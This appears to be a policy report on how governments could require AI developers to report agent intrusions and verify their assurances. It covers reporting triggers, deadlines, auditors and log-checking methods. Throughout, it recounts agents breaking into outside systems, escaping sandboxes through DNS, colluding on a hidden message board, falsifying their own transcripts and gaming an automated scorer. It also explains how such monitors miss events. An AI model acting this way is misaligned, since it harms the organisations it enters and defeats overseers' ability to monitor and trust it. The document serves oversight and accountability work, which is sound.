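Audits and signed assurances make each other more useful. An auditor needs a definite claim to test, and "the company monitored every connected run" is much easier to test than "the company manages its risks well". An executive will also take more care over a statement if an auditor will read the records behind it.

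### Secrecy

Developers' most serious objection to outside access is that it could expose the secrets they most need to protect. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, compromised credentials, and access that continues after the evaluator's work has ended. The paper draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and was produced with support from Google. It recommends limiting each evaluator to the information the task needs, for as long as the task needs it, and dividing responsibility for security between developers and evaluators, rather than keeping evaluators out. It does not cover access by government regulators.

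Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time to evaluate it. Access to the model ranges from sending it questions to inspecting and modifying its internal parameters. To manage the risks of giving access, they suggest controls that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file an auditor opens, and rooms where auditors read documents on site. They add that protecting an evaluator's access takes staff time, which a company can reduce by following a common standard and appointing one person to deal with the evaluator.

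Both works are about testing what a model can do. A search for past intrusions requires less of the most sensitive kind of access, because the evaluator reads transcripts and network logs and doesn't need to copy or modify the model's weights. This removes much of the risk of model theft. But the logs also contain secrets, such as customers' data, unpublished research methods and details of flaws that other organisations have not yet repaired. An evaluator's notes on the Medicare portal would have been useful to a criminal until Services Australia took the portal offline. The evaluator should therefore read such records on the developer's premises and take away only the findings.

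Time may limit outside evaluators more than secrecy does. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's retrospective review spanned "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as quoted by Information Age. No outsider could verify a search on that scale in a week, which is a reason to give evaluators ongoing access.

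### Captured auditors and box-ticking

If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts, earned $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and $27 million from other work for it. An embedded evaluator may be easier to influence than a visiting auditor, because the evaluator has worked beside the developer's staff for months and may hope for a job there.

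An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that a government can reduce this problem. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) found that auditors under the usual arrangement reported 7 per cent of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 per cent. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in that group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

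Chimney emissions are easier to measure than agents' behaviour, and Gujarat had many auditors to choose from, whereas few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Random assignment may therefore be impractical for AI. A central fund financed by developers could still pay evaluators, and a second evaluator could repeat the checks. Barring evaluators from joining the developer for a year or two after their work ends would also help, though it might deter some of the few qualified people.

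Box-ticking is harder to prevent, because a developer can satisfy almost any form with standard wording. The best protection is to ask for details that take work to produce, which in the search statement would include the number of runs, the records left out, the method, and how many transcripts staff read. A regulator could then ask the evaluator to pick one week from the quarter at random and repeat the search. If the developer's figures for that week were wrong, the regulator would have good reason to distrust its other figures.

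## Which events to report, to whom and how fast

A reporting law needs a trigger, the kind of event that starts the duty to report. Views on reporting differ first on what the trigger should be. The trigger determines how much a government learns and affects how soon, because a company can tell within an hour of reading its logs whether some triggers have been met, while others take weeks to assess.

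### Four triggers and four invented events

Legislators have four broad triggers to choose from:

- actual harm: the agent's action led to a listed harm such as death or serious damage, which the EU definition and most of the American state definition require;
- unauthorised access: the agent reached a system or data without the owner's permission, whatever happened next;
- loss of control: the agent took a significant action that broke limits its developer or operator had set, much as in the federal agencies' voluntary definition;
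- near miss: the event could have caused harm but did not.

Suppose a developer gives an agent web access and a series of research tasks, and four things happen:

- Blocked login. The agent guesses passwords for a hospital's staff server. The server refuses them all and the agent gives up.
- Public files. A transport agency publishes its accident reports but blocks automated visitors from downloading them. The agent gets round the block and downloads them.
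- Unpublished figures. The agent enters the internal part of a health department's website and copies monthly totals that the department planned to publish later.
- False form. Asked to explain how to register a business, the agent registers a fictitious one on the real government website, where anyone can fill in the form.

The table shows whether the developer would have to report each event, assuming it had told the agent to respect access restrictions and submit nothing real.

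| Event | Actual harm | Unauthorised access | Loss of control | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked login | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public files | No | Arguable | Yes | Probably not |
| Unpublished figures | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if more sensitive data was within reach |
| False form | No, unless an official acts on it and serious harm follows | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if it could have caused harm |

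The harm trigger misses nearly all of these events. That is a weakness, even if nobody suffered and officials have more important things to read, because the amount of harm often depends on luck. An agent that copied monthly totals might have copied patients' records if the department had kept them on the same server.

An engineer can usually apply the access trigger from the logs, without judging why the model acted as it did. The public files are a difficult case because the developer could say that the reports were open to everyone. A law could settle this by stating that getting round a technical barrier counts, whatever is behind it. The access trigger misses the false form because the agent was free to open the page and press the button. Anthropic's visa applications and false police tip were events of this kind. Legislators could cover such events by making false submissions to public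 authorities a separate trigger.

The loss-of-control trigger covers all four events, but only because of the instructions in the example. A developer that had told its agent nothing about access restrictions could argue that the agent broke no limit. The trigger can also miss an agent that follows its instructions. In a test that the security firm Irregular ran with an OpenAI model, the made-up target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real one. This intrusion showed little loss of control, because the model was attacking the target it had been given.

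The near-miss trigger requires guessing what might have happened. Two careful engineers could disagree about whether a model that tried three wrong passwords came close to harming a hospital.

Arnold and Llerena would choose events by how much they are likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as hacking, and failures of safety or security. They also want regulators to be able to revise the list, because an event may become less informative once people understand it well. That is a good argument for giving a regulator the power to make rules. But their test would work badly as the trigger for a report, because each company would have to judge what officials would find surprising. OpenAI later said it had not disclosed its agents' takeover of the German wiki because the episode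 wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. If companies had to report only what was new, the resemblance could have been a valid excuse.

Unauthorised access, with false submissions added, is the best of the four triggers for a reporting duty with a short deadline. Near misses and other losses of control are also worth knowing about, but a government rarely needs to hear of each one within days.

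### Intrusions during testing

Tests need their own rule because testers often want the model to misbehave. Axios reports that Anthropic's published safety document for Claude Opus 5.5 recorded attempts to escape a sandbox in 1.5 per cent of test runs. Anthropic emphasised that these were adversarial experiments in which the model could not complete the task any other way. It would be pointless to report each attempt as a separate incident.

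Legislators could define an intrusion by who owns the affected system. An agent's behaviour would be a test result as long as it affected only systems belonging to the developer or the evaluator, and an intrusion once it entered anyone else's system without permission, whatever the test was for. This rule is easier to apply than California's exception, which depends on what the evaluation was designed to elicit. If an agent broke out to the internet without entering anyone else's system, that would still count as a loss of control.

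Deciding who must report is harder when one organization developed the model, another ran the test and a third owns the system the agent entered. This happened at least twice in the summer of 2026.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the July tests in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, and had deliberately given the agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. OpenAI, whose model had taken two of the actions, says it heard about them only on 3 August (OpenAI, 2026). If the law had bound only developers, OpenAI would have had nothing to report for those six days. It also could not have stopped the agents, because AISI was running them and held the logs.

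Irregular tests models for several developers. It told OpenAI on 29 July that a configuration error had let models under test reach the internet. Anthropic disclosed intrusions from the same problem on 30 July, and Meta did so on 5 August. According to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, Google confirmed only on 18 September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during Irregular's tests. These accounts do not establish whether Google's cases had the same cause or when Irregular learned of them. But the public heard about one evaluator's tests from four developers over seven weeks. Irregular could have told an authority about every case it knew of in a single report.

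But an evaluator has reasons to keep quiet, since the developers are its customers and its contracts may forbid it to discuss what it finds. So the duty to report should fall on whoever runs the agent, and it should override any confidentiality clause. The evaluator should also have to tell the developer the same day, because the developer may know that somebody else is testing the same model under similar conditions. The developer should have to file its own report unless it has confirmed that the evaluator already has. Some events would then produce two reports, which is a minor drawback.

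After these cases, OpenAI promised "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes" for outside tests. A contract can specify what the developer and evaluator must tell each other, but a victim or a government usually could not enforce it.

AISI, which is part of a government, published its account voluntarily, contacted the people and organisations affected, and planned an independent review by METR. A law that covers evaluators should include government ones and require them to report to another body, since an institute can hardly supervise itself.

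### Who should receive the report

The victim needs the report most urgently because it can fix the weakness, but it may misjudge the report, as Services Australia did with the Medicare notice. At the October hearing, Jason Kwon of OpenAI said the company had learned to use all the right channels so that several parts of government knew what was happening.

The simplest solution is for the developer to send the same notice to the victim and the national cyber agency at the same time. The agency can judge the technical risk and, if necessary, trace the owner of a neglected system such as a dormant wiki. An AI regulator is mainly interested in patterns across many cases, so the agency can forward it a copy a little later.

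Each notice should name someone who can answer technical questions immediately. The Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI's Australian team on 16 September, the day after it heard of the Medicare intrusion. The next day it helped arrange a call with the company's security staff in San Francisco for five days later, according to Information Age.

Public disclosure can follow once the victim has made repairs. Under the voluntary scheme it introduced on 16 September, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify a third party, have no fixed timetable. For these, OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM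 says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

Events with a victim therefore have the loosest deadline. This is defensible for publication, but for private notice these events should have the tightest deadline. The scheme also left officials unsure what it covered. On 18 September an employee in Katy Gallagher's office, who had read about the six- and 12-day limits in the news, asked Services Australia whether they applied to the Medicare breach.

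### When a company becomes aware

Reporting deadlines usually run from when an organization becomes aware of an event. But software now scans most of an AI developer's logs and may flag an event long before a person looks at it.

When a company catches an event live, the exact moment it became aware hardly matters. On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got round network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. An automatic shutdown then failed, and engineers needed another two and a half hours to stop the run by hand. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on the same day whether a lawyer dated OpenAI's awareness from the alert, the acknowledgement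 or the moment somebody understood what had happened.

The choice of when awareness begins matters much more in a search of old records. Information Age reported that by October OpenAI was using its own models to help review about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. In a search that large, software could flag an intrusion weeks before anyone reads the transcript. If awareness begins only when a person reads it, the company can gain time by employing too few readers, but if awareness begins with the software's flag, every false alarm starts a deadline.

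A law could combine the two. Awareness would begin when an employee reads enough to reasonably believe that an intrusion happened, or a fixed time after the software's flag if nobody has read it by then. The fixed time might be 24 hours for a live alert and 14 days for a flag in old records. Suppose monitoring software raises an alert at 6 p.m. on Friday and the first person reads it at 9 a.m. on Monday. With a 72-hour limit, the three rules give these deadlines:

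| Awareness begins | Notice due |
|---|---|
| When the software raises the alert | Monday, 6 p.m. |
| When a person reads it | Thursday, 9 a.m. |
| When a person reads it, or after 24 hours at the latest | Tuesday, 6 p.m. |

Under the combined rule, the company has a day and a half after the weekend to act, and it would gain nothing by leaving the alert unread longer.

The main objection is that a developer could make its monitoring software less sensitive so that it raises fewer alerts. A regulator could ask an outside evaluator to check the settings, but the evaluator would need to know a lot about how the monitoring works. No definition of awareness removes this problem, because a company can't become aware of something that neither its staff nor its software looks for.

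### An early notice followed by detail

A law can require either one full report or a short early notice with details to follow. One argument for a single report is that early information is often wrong, and a false alarm might lead an agency to take a useful service offline. Another is that writing an early notice takes engineers away from containing the intrusion.

OpenAI's experience with the Medicare portal is evidence against delaying notice to gather facts. The company spent a month gathering them, and its notice was still unreliable. Kwon told the inquiry that the company's response was "not good enough" and that it should have informed those affected much sooner.

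A generous deadline for a single full report would have changed nothing. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, so a report due within 30 days could have arrived as late as 11 September, a day after OpenAI actually wrote. A notice due within 72 hours could have been as short as this invented example, which uses facts that OpenAI probably had by mid-August:

> One of our AI agents entered your Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June and ran commands on the server. It read internal files and wrote at least one. We do not yet know everything it read, so please treat any passwords stored there as exposed. The agent is no longer running. [Name] can answer technical questions at any hour on [number].

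The agency could have acted on this the same day.

AISI's case also shows how little time an early notice needs. Its staff knew on the morning of 28 July that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, and that was enough to warn the project. A full report had to wait until they had read all 122 runs and established whether anything similar had happened elsewhere, which took hours and days more.

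Arnold and Llerena accept a simple notice followed by a thorough report where rapid reporting would interfere with containing an incident. They would reserve fast deadlines for the most severe incidents and let companies report many others, including events like the Hugging Face intrusion, more slowly. A slower schedule makes sense for the full report, but less so for the notice to the victim, who may have a weakness that only the victim can repair. A fixed limit of a few days should not be a great burden. Dave Orr of Anthropic told the inquiry that his company would already notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner".

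Early notices will contain mistakes, so the law should not penalise an honest error that a company corrects promptly. Otherwise, the company's lawyers will hold the notice back until they have checked every word.

### How an existing deadline works

Australia's experience with privacy breaches suggests that a duty to report doesn't by itself produce prompt reports. The Australian National Audit Office examined how Services Australia, the agency that OpenAI's agent later broke into, handled its duty to notify the privacy regulator. Of the 165 notices the agency sent between the financial years 2018–19 and 2024–25, it sent 117 (71 per cent) at least 50 days after it became aware of the incident.

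The Privacy Act allows 30 days to assess a suspected breach and then requires notice "as soon as practicable". Much of Services Australia's delay arose during the assessment. Of its 170 confirmed breaches between July 2019 and June 2025, it assessed only 46 within 30 days. In internal briefings, the agency blamed a rise in incidents. It also told the auditors that notifying the people affected was complex, because staff had to extract the right data and consider customers who might be vulnerable. That reasonably explains late letters to customers, but not late notice to the regulator.

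Services Australia is only one public agency, and its breaches were of a different kind. An AI developer that finds an intrusion may have to notify one victim rather than hundreds. Still, the agency's record is a reason to be wary of triggers that require judgement. It had to decide whether each breach was likely to cause serious harm, and a developer under a harm trigger would face the same kind of question. Deciding whether an agent entered a system without permission should take less time. A fixed number of days for giving notice would also leave less room for delay than "as soon as practicable" does.

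In September 2023, an internal audit criticised the delays. Services Australia still missed the 30-day limit in 2023–24 but met it in 2024–25. Scrutiny may have helped, but ANAO did not test this.

### The risk of too many reports

A broad reporting trigger could send authorities more reports than they can handle. In late September, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, ranging from bypassing safeguards to hijacking websites. The incidents included failed attempts, as well as tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave, and most were not known to have caused harm.

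If the total were 30,000 reports and each took an official one hour to read, reading them all would be about a year's full-time work for 18 people. A large government could afford this, but those officials would spend most of their time on trivial events and might overlook a serious one. Services Australia's tip-off inbox is a small example of this problem. Gallagher said it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware.

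Australia could create this problem. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* quotes Albanese describing mandatory reports of "misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents". OpenAI defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. If the law used a similar definition, developers could have to report most of the incidents in Axios's account.

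An access trigger would produce far fewer reports. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. That number was likely to rise as the company continued its review, and some organisations may have had several incidents. But the count is hundreds of times smaller than the total Axios reported, which also covers Anthropic.

The alternative is to filter events before reporting them, as Services Australia does with privacy incidents. Over three years the agency recorded 20,648 potential incidents and substantiated 6,042 of them. It found that 144 met the legal test for notification, about one in 143 potential incidents. This kept the regulator's workload small, but much of the delay arose during the filtering. A government that wants few reports and wants them fast therefore needs a trigger that staff can apply quickly.

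For everything else, a developer could send regular totals. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reporting for many matters and would let companies anonymise and aggregate some reports. If a model tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of 100,000 adversarial runs, its developer could report that rate instead of filing 1,500 forms. The rate would be more useful, because a regulator could compare it with the previous quarter's. OpenAI's voluntary reports lack such rates. The company warned that its first six reports described individual cases and were not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

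The law also has to define what counts as a single incident. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs but described them as a few connected behaviours, mostly by one agent. Depending on the definition, these could require 19 reports, 10 or one. A developer should be able to group events with a common cause in one report if the report lists every outside system involved and the developer still warns each owner separately.

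## Whether an assurance of no intrusions can be verified

One transcript can prove that an agent broke into a system, but a government can't fully verify a developer's assurance that its agents made no intrusions, because an intrusion may be in a run that nobody searched or that somebody searched badly. The government can still estimate how many intrusions a search probably missed. It can also check an assurance about the government's own computers much better than one about everybody's.

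Developers' searches and monitoring failed in several ways in 2026:

- Staff left out records. Anthropic overlooked a batch of transcripts in its July review.
- Agents falsified records. Some of those in the Hugging Face attack altered the transcripts of their own actions.
- Software underrated events. OpenAI's monitoring did not flag all of its agents' outside connections as seriously as it should have.
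- People misjudged alerts. On 27 June a monitoring tool warned OpenAI of suspicious activity by its agents, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### The searches by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI is working back through its records "month by month" (The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*), looking for unauthorised access to websites, changes to them, and the use of passwords and other credentials. The records come to about 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes. AI systems running on about 7,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI, pick out possible cases for human investigators to examine (TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026)). OpenAI puts the cost at more than US$500,000 a day.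 That is about $3 per GPU per hour, roughly what it costs to rent one, so the figure may leave out the investigators' time.

By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, and it expects to notify more. OpenAI also writes to organisations when it cannot tell whether they meant the information to be public, so the total is not a count of intrusions.

An assurance based on an unfinished search can quickly go out of date. On 28 September OpenAI published its account of incidents involving four Australian bodies. About a day later it discovered that its agents had also entered a New South Wales government website in June and reached non-public historical bushfire data. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI told the state government and the Signals Directorate after a 48-hour review. This was much faster than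 in the Medicare portal case, which took about a month, but OpenAI still took about three months to find the New South Wales intrusion.

Narrow wording can also make an assurance sound more reassuring than it is. In late July OpenAI said its review to date had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). It found the Medicare intrusion on 11 August, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The July statement was still accurate because the Medicare case was smaller, but an Australian official reading it in July would have learned nothing about the intrusion into the Medicare portal.

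On 6 October, Dave Orr of Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that the company had been running a "lengthy, deep investigation" since the Hugging Face intrusion and had found no breaches of Australian government systems, The Straits Times reported. Three days later, Anthropic published its report on the visa applications, the false police tip and other incidents. None of the published cases involved an Australian government system, so they don't contradict Orr, but they do show that an assurance depends on which records a company searches. The July review covered cybersecurity evaluations, while several of the October cases came from ordinary tasks such as filling in forms. An assurance based on the July review could have been honest and still missed incidents of that kind.

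### How much a clean search is worth

The recall of a search is the share of intrusions it finds. If K intrusions happened and each is detected independently, a search with recall r has a (1 − r)^K chance of finding none of them.

| Recall | Chance of finding nothing if 1 intrusion happened | If 3 happened | If 10 happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.8% | Less than 0.001% |
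| 95% | 5% | 0.01% | Less than 0.001% |

A search that finds no intrusions is therefore strong evidence against ten intrusions but fairly weak evidence against one. This is a problem for governments, because a single intrusion into one portal caused a political crisis in Australia.

A search that finds no intrusions is still some evidence that none happened. Suppose officials think it equally likely that there was one intrusion or none. If a search with 80 per cent recall finds nothing, the chance that one happened falls to (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or about 17 per cent. With 50 per cent recall, it falls only to 33 per cent. Officials who don't know the recall can't do this calculation.

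Anthropic's July review found three intrusions, and staff later found a fourth in a batch of transcripts they had overlooked, so the review caught at most 75 per cent of the intrusions. If the search behind Orr's statement was no better, it had at least a 25 per cent chance of missing a lone intrusion into an Australian system. Four cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and Anthropic has since found the missing batch, so its searches may now catch a much larger share. But Orr's published answers gave the inquiry no better figure.

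### What a random sample can rule out

People cannot read every run, so a reviewer might read a random sample. If a share p of all runs contains an intrusion, the chance that n randomly chosen runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians treat as the 95 per cent upper bound on the intrusion rate. With 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 1 in 1,000, so if the developer carried out a million runs, about 1,000 could still contain intrusions.

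Even that bound assumes the reviewer recognises every intrusion. If the reviewer recognises only half, the bound doubles to about 2,000. Random sampling is almost useless for finding a single intrusion, since a reviewer would have to read 950,000 of the million runs to have a 95 per cent chance of including it.

Sampling only the runs that could have gone wrong lowers the bound. Suppose 40,000 of the million runs connected to anything outside the developer's network. If 3,000 runs drawn from those 40,000 were clean, the bound would fall to about 40 intrusions. That bound holds only if the list of connected runs is complete. Anthropic didn't know that its misconfigured test environments were online, so it might have left the runs that needed checking off such a list.

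### Estimating what the searchers missed

Two independent searches of the same records can show roughly how many cases both missed. Suppose Team A finds 40 intrusions, Team B finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. Team A found 20 of Team B's 30 cases, which suggests that it found about two-thirds of all intrusions. The total would then be about 60 (40 × 30 ÷ 20). The teams found 50 different cases between them, so they missed about 10. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

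The estimate is too low if both teams overlook the same kinds of intrusion. Suppose another 40 intrusions used a route that neither team knew to check. Neither list would change, so the teams would still estimate 60 when the true total was 100. They would have missed 50 intrusions, not the 10 implied by their estimate.

OpenAI found a blind spot of this kind after a model in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September. The model got round the network restrictions by using the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up internet addresses. OpenAI then discovered that other agents had reached outside services the same way. According to Mediafax, the company also found that some alerts had been misread because an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for was treated as a sign that it had not got out, even though it had contacted outside services. Two teams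 that both relied on that rule would have missed the same cases, so agreement between their lists would not have shown that the lists were complete.

Planted cases measure recall more directly. An outside evaluator adds invented intrusions to the records without telling the searchers which they are, then counts how many the searchers find. If they find 80 out of 100, recall is about 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 71 to 87 per cent. If the same search found 40 real intrusions, the true number would be about 50.

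Planted cases test only the stages they pass through. A false transcript slipped into an archive tests the filter and the human readers, but it can't reveal that the company failed to log a run. To test logging, the evaluator could set up a decoy server, run an agent instructed to break into it, and see whether the developer's ordinary search finds the event. The evaluator would also have to invent cases as difficult as the real ones, which is hard when the worrying intrusions are ones nobody has imagined.

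*Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (Kale, Zhang et al., 2025) tested how well live AI monitors detect agents that misbehave covertly, and found that the monitors became substantially less reliable when an agent knew it was being watched. Recall measured on agents that behave naturally may therefore overstate recall on agents that expect someone to read their transcripts, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

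### Four checks and the access they need

A government could combine several checks, since an intrusion that gets past one may not get past another. If three independent checks have 80, 70 and 50 per cent chances of catching an intrusion, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 3 per cent. The benefit mostly disappears if all three use the same incomplete records.

| Check | What it can prove | Access it needs |
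|---|---|---|
| Matching the developer's outbound traffic with government server logs | Which of the developer's runs contacted a government system, and when | The developer's network records and the government's own logs |
| Tamper-evident records | That nobody has changed or deleted a record since the developer logged it | A short code each day, and the records themselves when investigators need them |
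| Independent re-analysis | Whether the developer's account fits the records supplied | Transcripts, computing power to search them, and time |
| Staff interviews and whistleblower channels | That somebody knew of an intrusion or of a gap in monitoring | Private contact with staff, who need legal protection |

### Matching traffic with server logs

Comparing connection records is the best check for a government that wants to know about its own systems, because the government already holds half of the evidence. The developer lists every connection its agents made to government addresses, and officials compare the list with their server logs. If a portal logged 1,260 requests from the developer's network and the developer listed only 1,200, the other 60 need an explanation.

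A match proves contact, but officials must still work out whether the contact was an intrusion. A network record may show the same ordinary encrypted connection whether an agent downloaded a public table or ran commands on the server. The server's own log usually shows more, such as which page the agent requested and whether the server refused the request.

Hugging Face knew that it had an intruder before OpenAI did, but could not tell which model was responsible. It recovered about 17,600 of the intruding agents' actions, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Its statement, quoted in HRD's *OpenAI discloses more victims in rogue agent cyber incident*, described a swarm of short-lived computing environments controlled through public services. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether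 the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, and on 20 July its staff found evidence that its own agents were responsible, as Fortune reported. If someone had compared the two companies' records on 16 July, they might have identified OpenAI four days earlier.

Those public services are also the main weakness of this check. If an agent attacks through somebody else's server, the victim logs that server's address, which may not match any of the developer's. An agent that gets out through DNS may leave no entry in the developer's record of web traffic. A developer could sign its agents' requests cryptographically so that websites recognise them, but an agent that had bypassed the usual route would probably not send signed requests.

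Server logs can be useful without the developer's cooperation. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (collusion.wiki) describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Outside researchers found most of the posts in the public edit history of a German wiki that the agents had taken over. The researchers could reconstruct most deleted pages, but the wiki saved only edits of more than 64 characters, so some were lost. They also couldn't see the agents' internal reasoning or establish whether the task was part of training or testing. *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* (Hale, 2026) describes three months of alleged activity. If the hub kept complete logs, its operators could check the count, but they would need OpenAI's records to be sure whose agents were involved.

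Governments have to keep their logs long enough to check an assurance. A website that deletes its logs after 90 days would have lost every entry from June by 29 September, when OpenAI discovered the New South Wales intrusion. It would have deleted the Medicare entries a week after OpenAI's email of 10 September.

A government may also be reluctant to give a company a list of its neglected servers, and a company may not want to give officials a list of every site its agents visited, especially if the list includes customers' activity. An independent evaluator could hold both lists, or the two sides could use cryptographic methods that find the entries the lists have in common without revealing the rest.

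### Records that nobody can quietly change

A developer that wanted to hide an intrusion could edit or delete the transcript before an evaluator arrived. Tamper-evident records make this detectable. They rely on a hash, a short code that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from it. The procedure could be:

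1. The developer logs every run as it happens.
2. At the end of each day it computes a hash of that day's records together with the previous day's hash.
3. It sends the new hash to the government, which stores it.
4. If an evaluator later examines the records, the evaluator recomputes the hashes and compares them with the stored ones.

If somebody had altered a transcript from June, the hashes would stop matching from the transcript's date onwards. The check would reveal unusually little, because the government would receive only a line of characters a day and learn nothing about the contents until it had a reason to look.

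A hash can prove that a record hasn't changed since the developer logged it, but not that the record was true or that the developer logged everything. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had not preserved about 10 per cent of the logs of agent activity. A letter from a group of American state attorneys general, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), quotes reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests.

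Missing records limit recall. If 10 per cent of records are missing at random, even a perfect search of the rest would find only 90 per cent of all intrusions, and a search that finds 80 per cent of the intrusions in the surviving records would find 72 per cent overall. The real effect could be worse, because runs in which an agent interferes with the computers around it may be more likely than others to lose their logs.

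A developer could reduce this problem by numbering every run when it starts, before the agent can act, and including the list of numbers in the daily hash. A gap in the numbering would then be visible. Evaluators could also compare the logged runs with the total computing power used, since a large experiment that appears in only one of them needs explaining.

Records are more trustworthy if the agent cannot reach the system that writes them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger safeguard, in which separate devices attached to AI chips monitor what the chips do. The proposals are mainly for checking compliance between states, and Baker and colleagues warn that most of the technology still has to be built or tested. For the near future, it is more realistic to require a network recorder outside the agents' environment.

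A rule requiring developers to keep their logs for a year or two would cost them much less than searching the logs, though they may still object to the expense. At a commercial price of roughly 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing 50 petabytes would cost about $1 million a month, while OpenAI's search costs about $15 million a month.

### What METR could establish at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion is the best example of independent re-analysis. Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought (the text a model produces as it works through a problem). They also had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted on an improvised message board.

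METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks and believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. In July it had seemed that they broke in to steal the answers to their test, but METR found that they had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and about 700 joined the attack.

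The agents also researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had falsified parts of the record by running a different command from the one shown. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale. But anyone who relied entirely on those transcripts could have missed the commands the agents actually ran, and a hash computed afterwards would have shown only that the false version had not changed since.

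This finding also matters under California's law, where the duty to report the intrusion depended on deception. METR's evidence strengthens the argument that OpenAI had to report it, though a lawyer could reply that the agents were trying to fool a test scorer, not OpenAI's staff.

METR could not have certified that there were no other intrusions, and did not claim to. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the agents' earlier escapes or their later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiment, but METR analysed only those that had used the message board. An agent that broke into another organisation without using the board would not have been in the sample.

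Even within those limits, some activity was missing from the data. METR had so much to read that it relied heavily on AI agents, mainly using OpenAI's own models, and it said the agents were often unreliable. One agent described a malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious or deceptive. If the developer and the evaluator search with the same model, they will probably miss some of the same things, and comparing their results would underestimate what both missed. An evaluator should therefore use another company's model for at least part of the work, provided the developer can keep its data secure.

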